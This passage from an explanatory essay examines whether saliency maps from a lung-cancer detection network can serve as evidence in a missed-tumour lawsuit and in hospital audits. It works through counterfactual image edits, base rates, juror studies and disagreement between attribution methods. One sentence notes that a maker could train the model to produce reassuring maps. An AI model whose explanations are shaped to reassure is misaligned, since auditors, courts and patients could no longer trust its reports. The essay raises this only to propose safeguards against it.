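|---|---|
| 3% | The network counted the tumour as evidence of cancer, but too weakly |
| 8% | The output did not depend on the tumour |
| 15% | The network counted the tumour as evidence against cancer |

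The expert should make similar edits elsewhere in the lungs, in case the editing itself changes the score. A result of 3 per cent would also cast doubt on the map, because it should then have highlighted the tumour at least faintly.

The map is even weaker evidence about the radiologist, since a saved file does not show that anyone looked at it. If the logs show that the radiologist opened it, the lawyer could argue that a highlight on the diaphragm should have been a warning, but that depends on how often maps look odd when the network is right. Suppose the network reports 1,000 X-rays as normal, and 50 of them contain a missed tumour. If 70 per cent of the maps for missed tumours look odd, and so do 60 per cent of the others, there are 35 + 570 = 605 odd maps. Only 5.8 per cent of those come from a missed tumour, compared with 5 per cent of all 1,000, so the radiologist would have had little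 reason to treat an odd map as a warning.

A better test of negligence is whether competent colleagues would have seen the tumour. To test this, independent radiologists could read the X-ray among many others, without seeing the map or knowing how the case ended. Jurors, however, may also be influenced by what the AI reported. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The laypeople sided with the patient more often when the AI had found the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. The experiment did not test saliency maps, but if a bright patch happened to fall on the tumour, jurors might think the AI had found it, even though its output was "normal".

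A single missed tumour is weak evidence that the maker's network is defective. If the maker states in the instructions that the network finds 90 per cent of tumours, it will miss 10 in 100 when performing as described. The patient would have a stronger case if the maker knew, but did not disclose, that the network found only 18 of 60 small tumours near the collarbone, compared with 45 of 60 elsewhere in the lungs. The map might prompt someone to make that comparison, although the position of the missed tumour would be reason enough. The patient could also argue that the display drew the radiologist's attention to the wrong side. To support this, an expert would need to compare radiologists reading similar X-rays with and without the map.

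### Could each side choose a map that suits it?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular attribution methods often give different explanations of the same output. Their study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, used images, text and tabular data. It also found that practitioners resolved the disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. In a lawsuit, each side has an incentive to choose the rule that favors its case.

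Suppose that six methods are available and each has a 30 per cent chance of highlighting the missed tumour, independently of the others. The probability that at least one highlights it and at least one does not is

$$1-0.7^6-0.3^6\approx 0.88 .$$

In 88 per cent of such cases, the patient's expert could present a map that highlights the tumour and argue that the radiologist ignored it, while the radiologist's expert could present a map that doesn't highlight it. Real methods are not independent, which lowers the figure, but each also has settings, such as the baseline, layer and class, that give the experts more maps to choose from. Neither expert would need to falsify anything. The model's maker has even more freedom, because it can train the model to produce reassuring maps.

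A maker can reduce this freedom by choosing the method and all its settings before release, publishing the method's results on randomisation and deletion tests, and having the software save the map with the model's version number. This prevents anyone from choosing a method after seeing what it shows for the disputed X-ray, but the maker can still choose in advance a method that generally makes its product look good. A court could therefore give both sides' experts access to the network and require them to report every method they tried. It could also have them agree on how to edit the X-ray before either sees the new output.

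### Does an imperfect record still help an audit?

A defender of saliency maps could reply that an audit does not need every map to be right. An auditor looks for patterns across many cases and can then test them, so maps that are somewhat informative may still save a lot of work.

Suppose a hospital has 400 known misses, 20 of which happened because the network reacted to a text label that a new scanner prints on its images. The saved saliency maps highlight the label in 12 of these 20 cases and in 38 of the other 380, where it did not affect the output. An auditor who inspects these 50 cases would find 12 label-related misses, whereas 50 cases chosen at random would contain two or three on average. The auditor could then remove the label from the 50 images and run the network again to see which outputs depended on it.

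This is a good argument for using maps to decide where to look for faults, but not for using them to rule faults out, since the maps in this example failed to flag 8 of the 20 cases. If the hospital had logged which scanner took each image, sorting the misses by scanner could have exposed the problem without any maps. Maps are more useful when nobody has recorded the relevant detail.

The same applies after release. If the share of maps that highlight areas outside the lungs rises from 10 to 25 per cent in one month, the images have probably changed in some way, and somebody should inspect them. This comparison works only while the network stays the same, because retraining alone can change the maps. After an update, the auditor would have to run the new network on the old images to get a new baseline, which is possible only if the hospital kept them.
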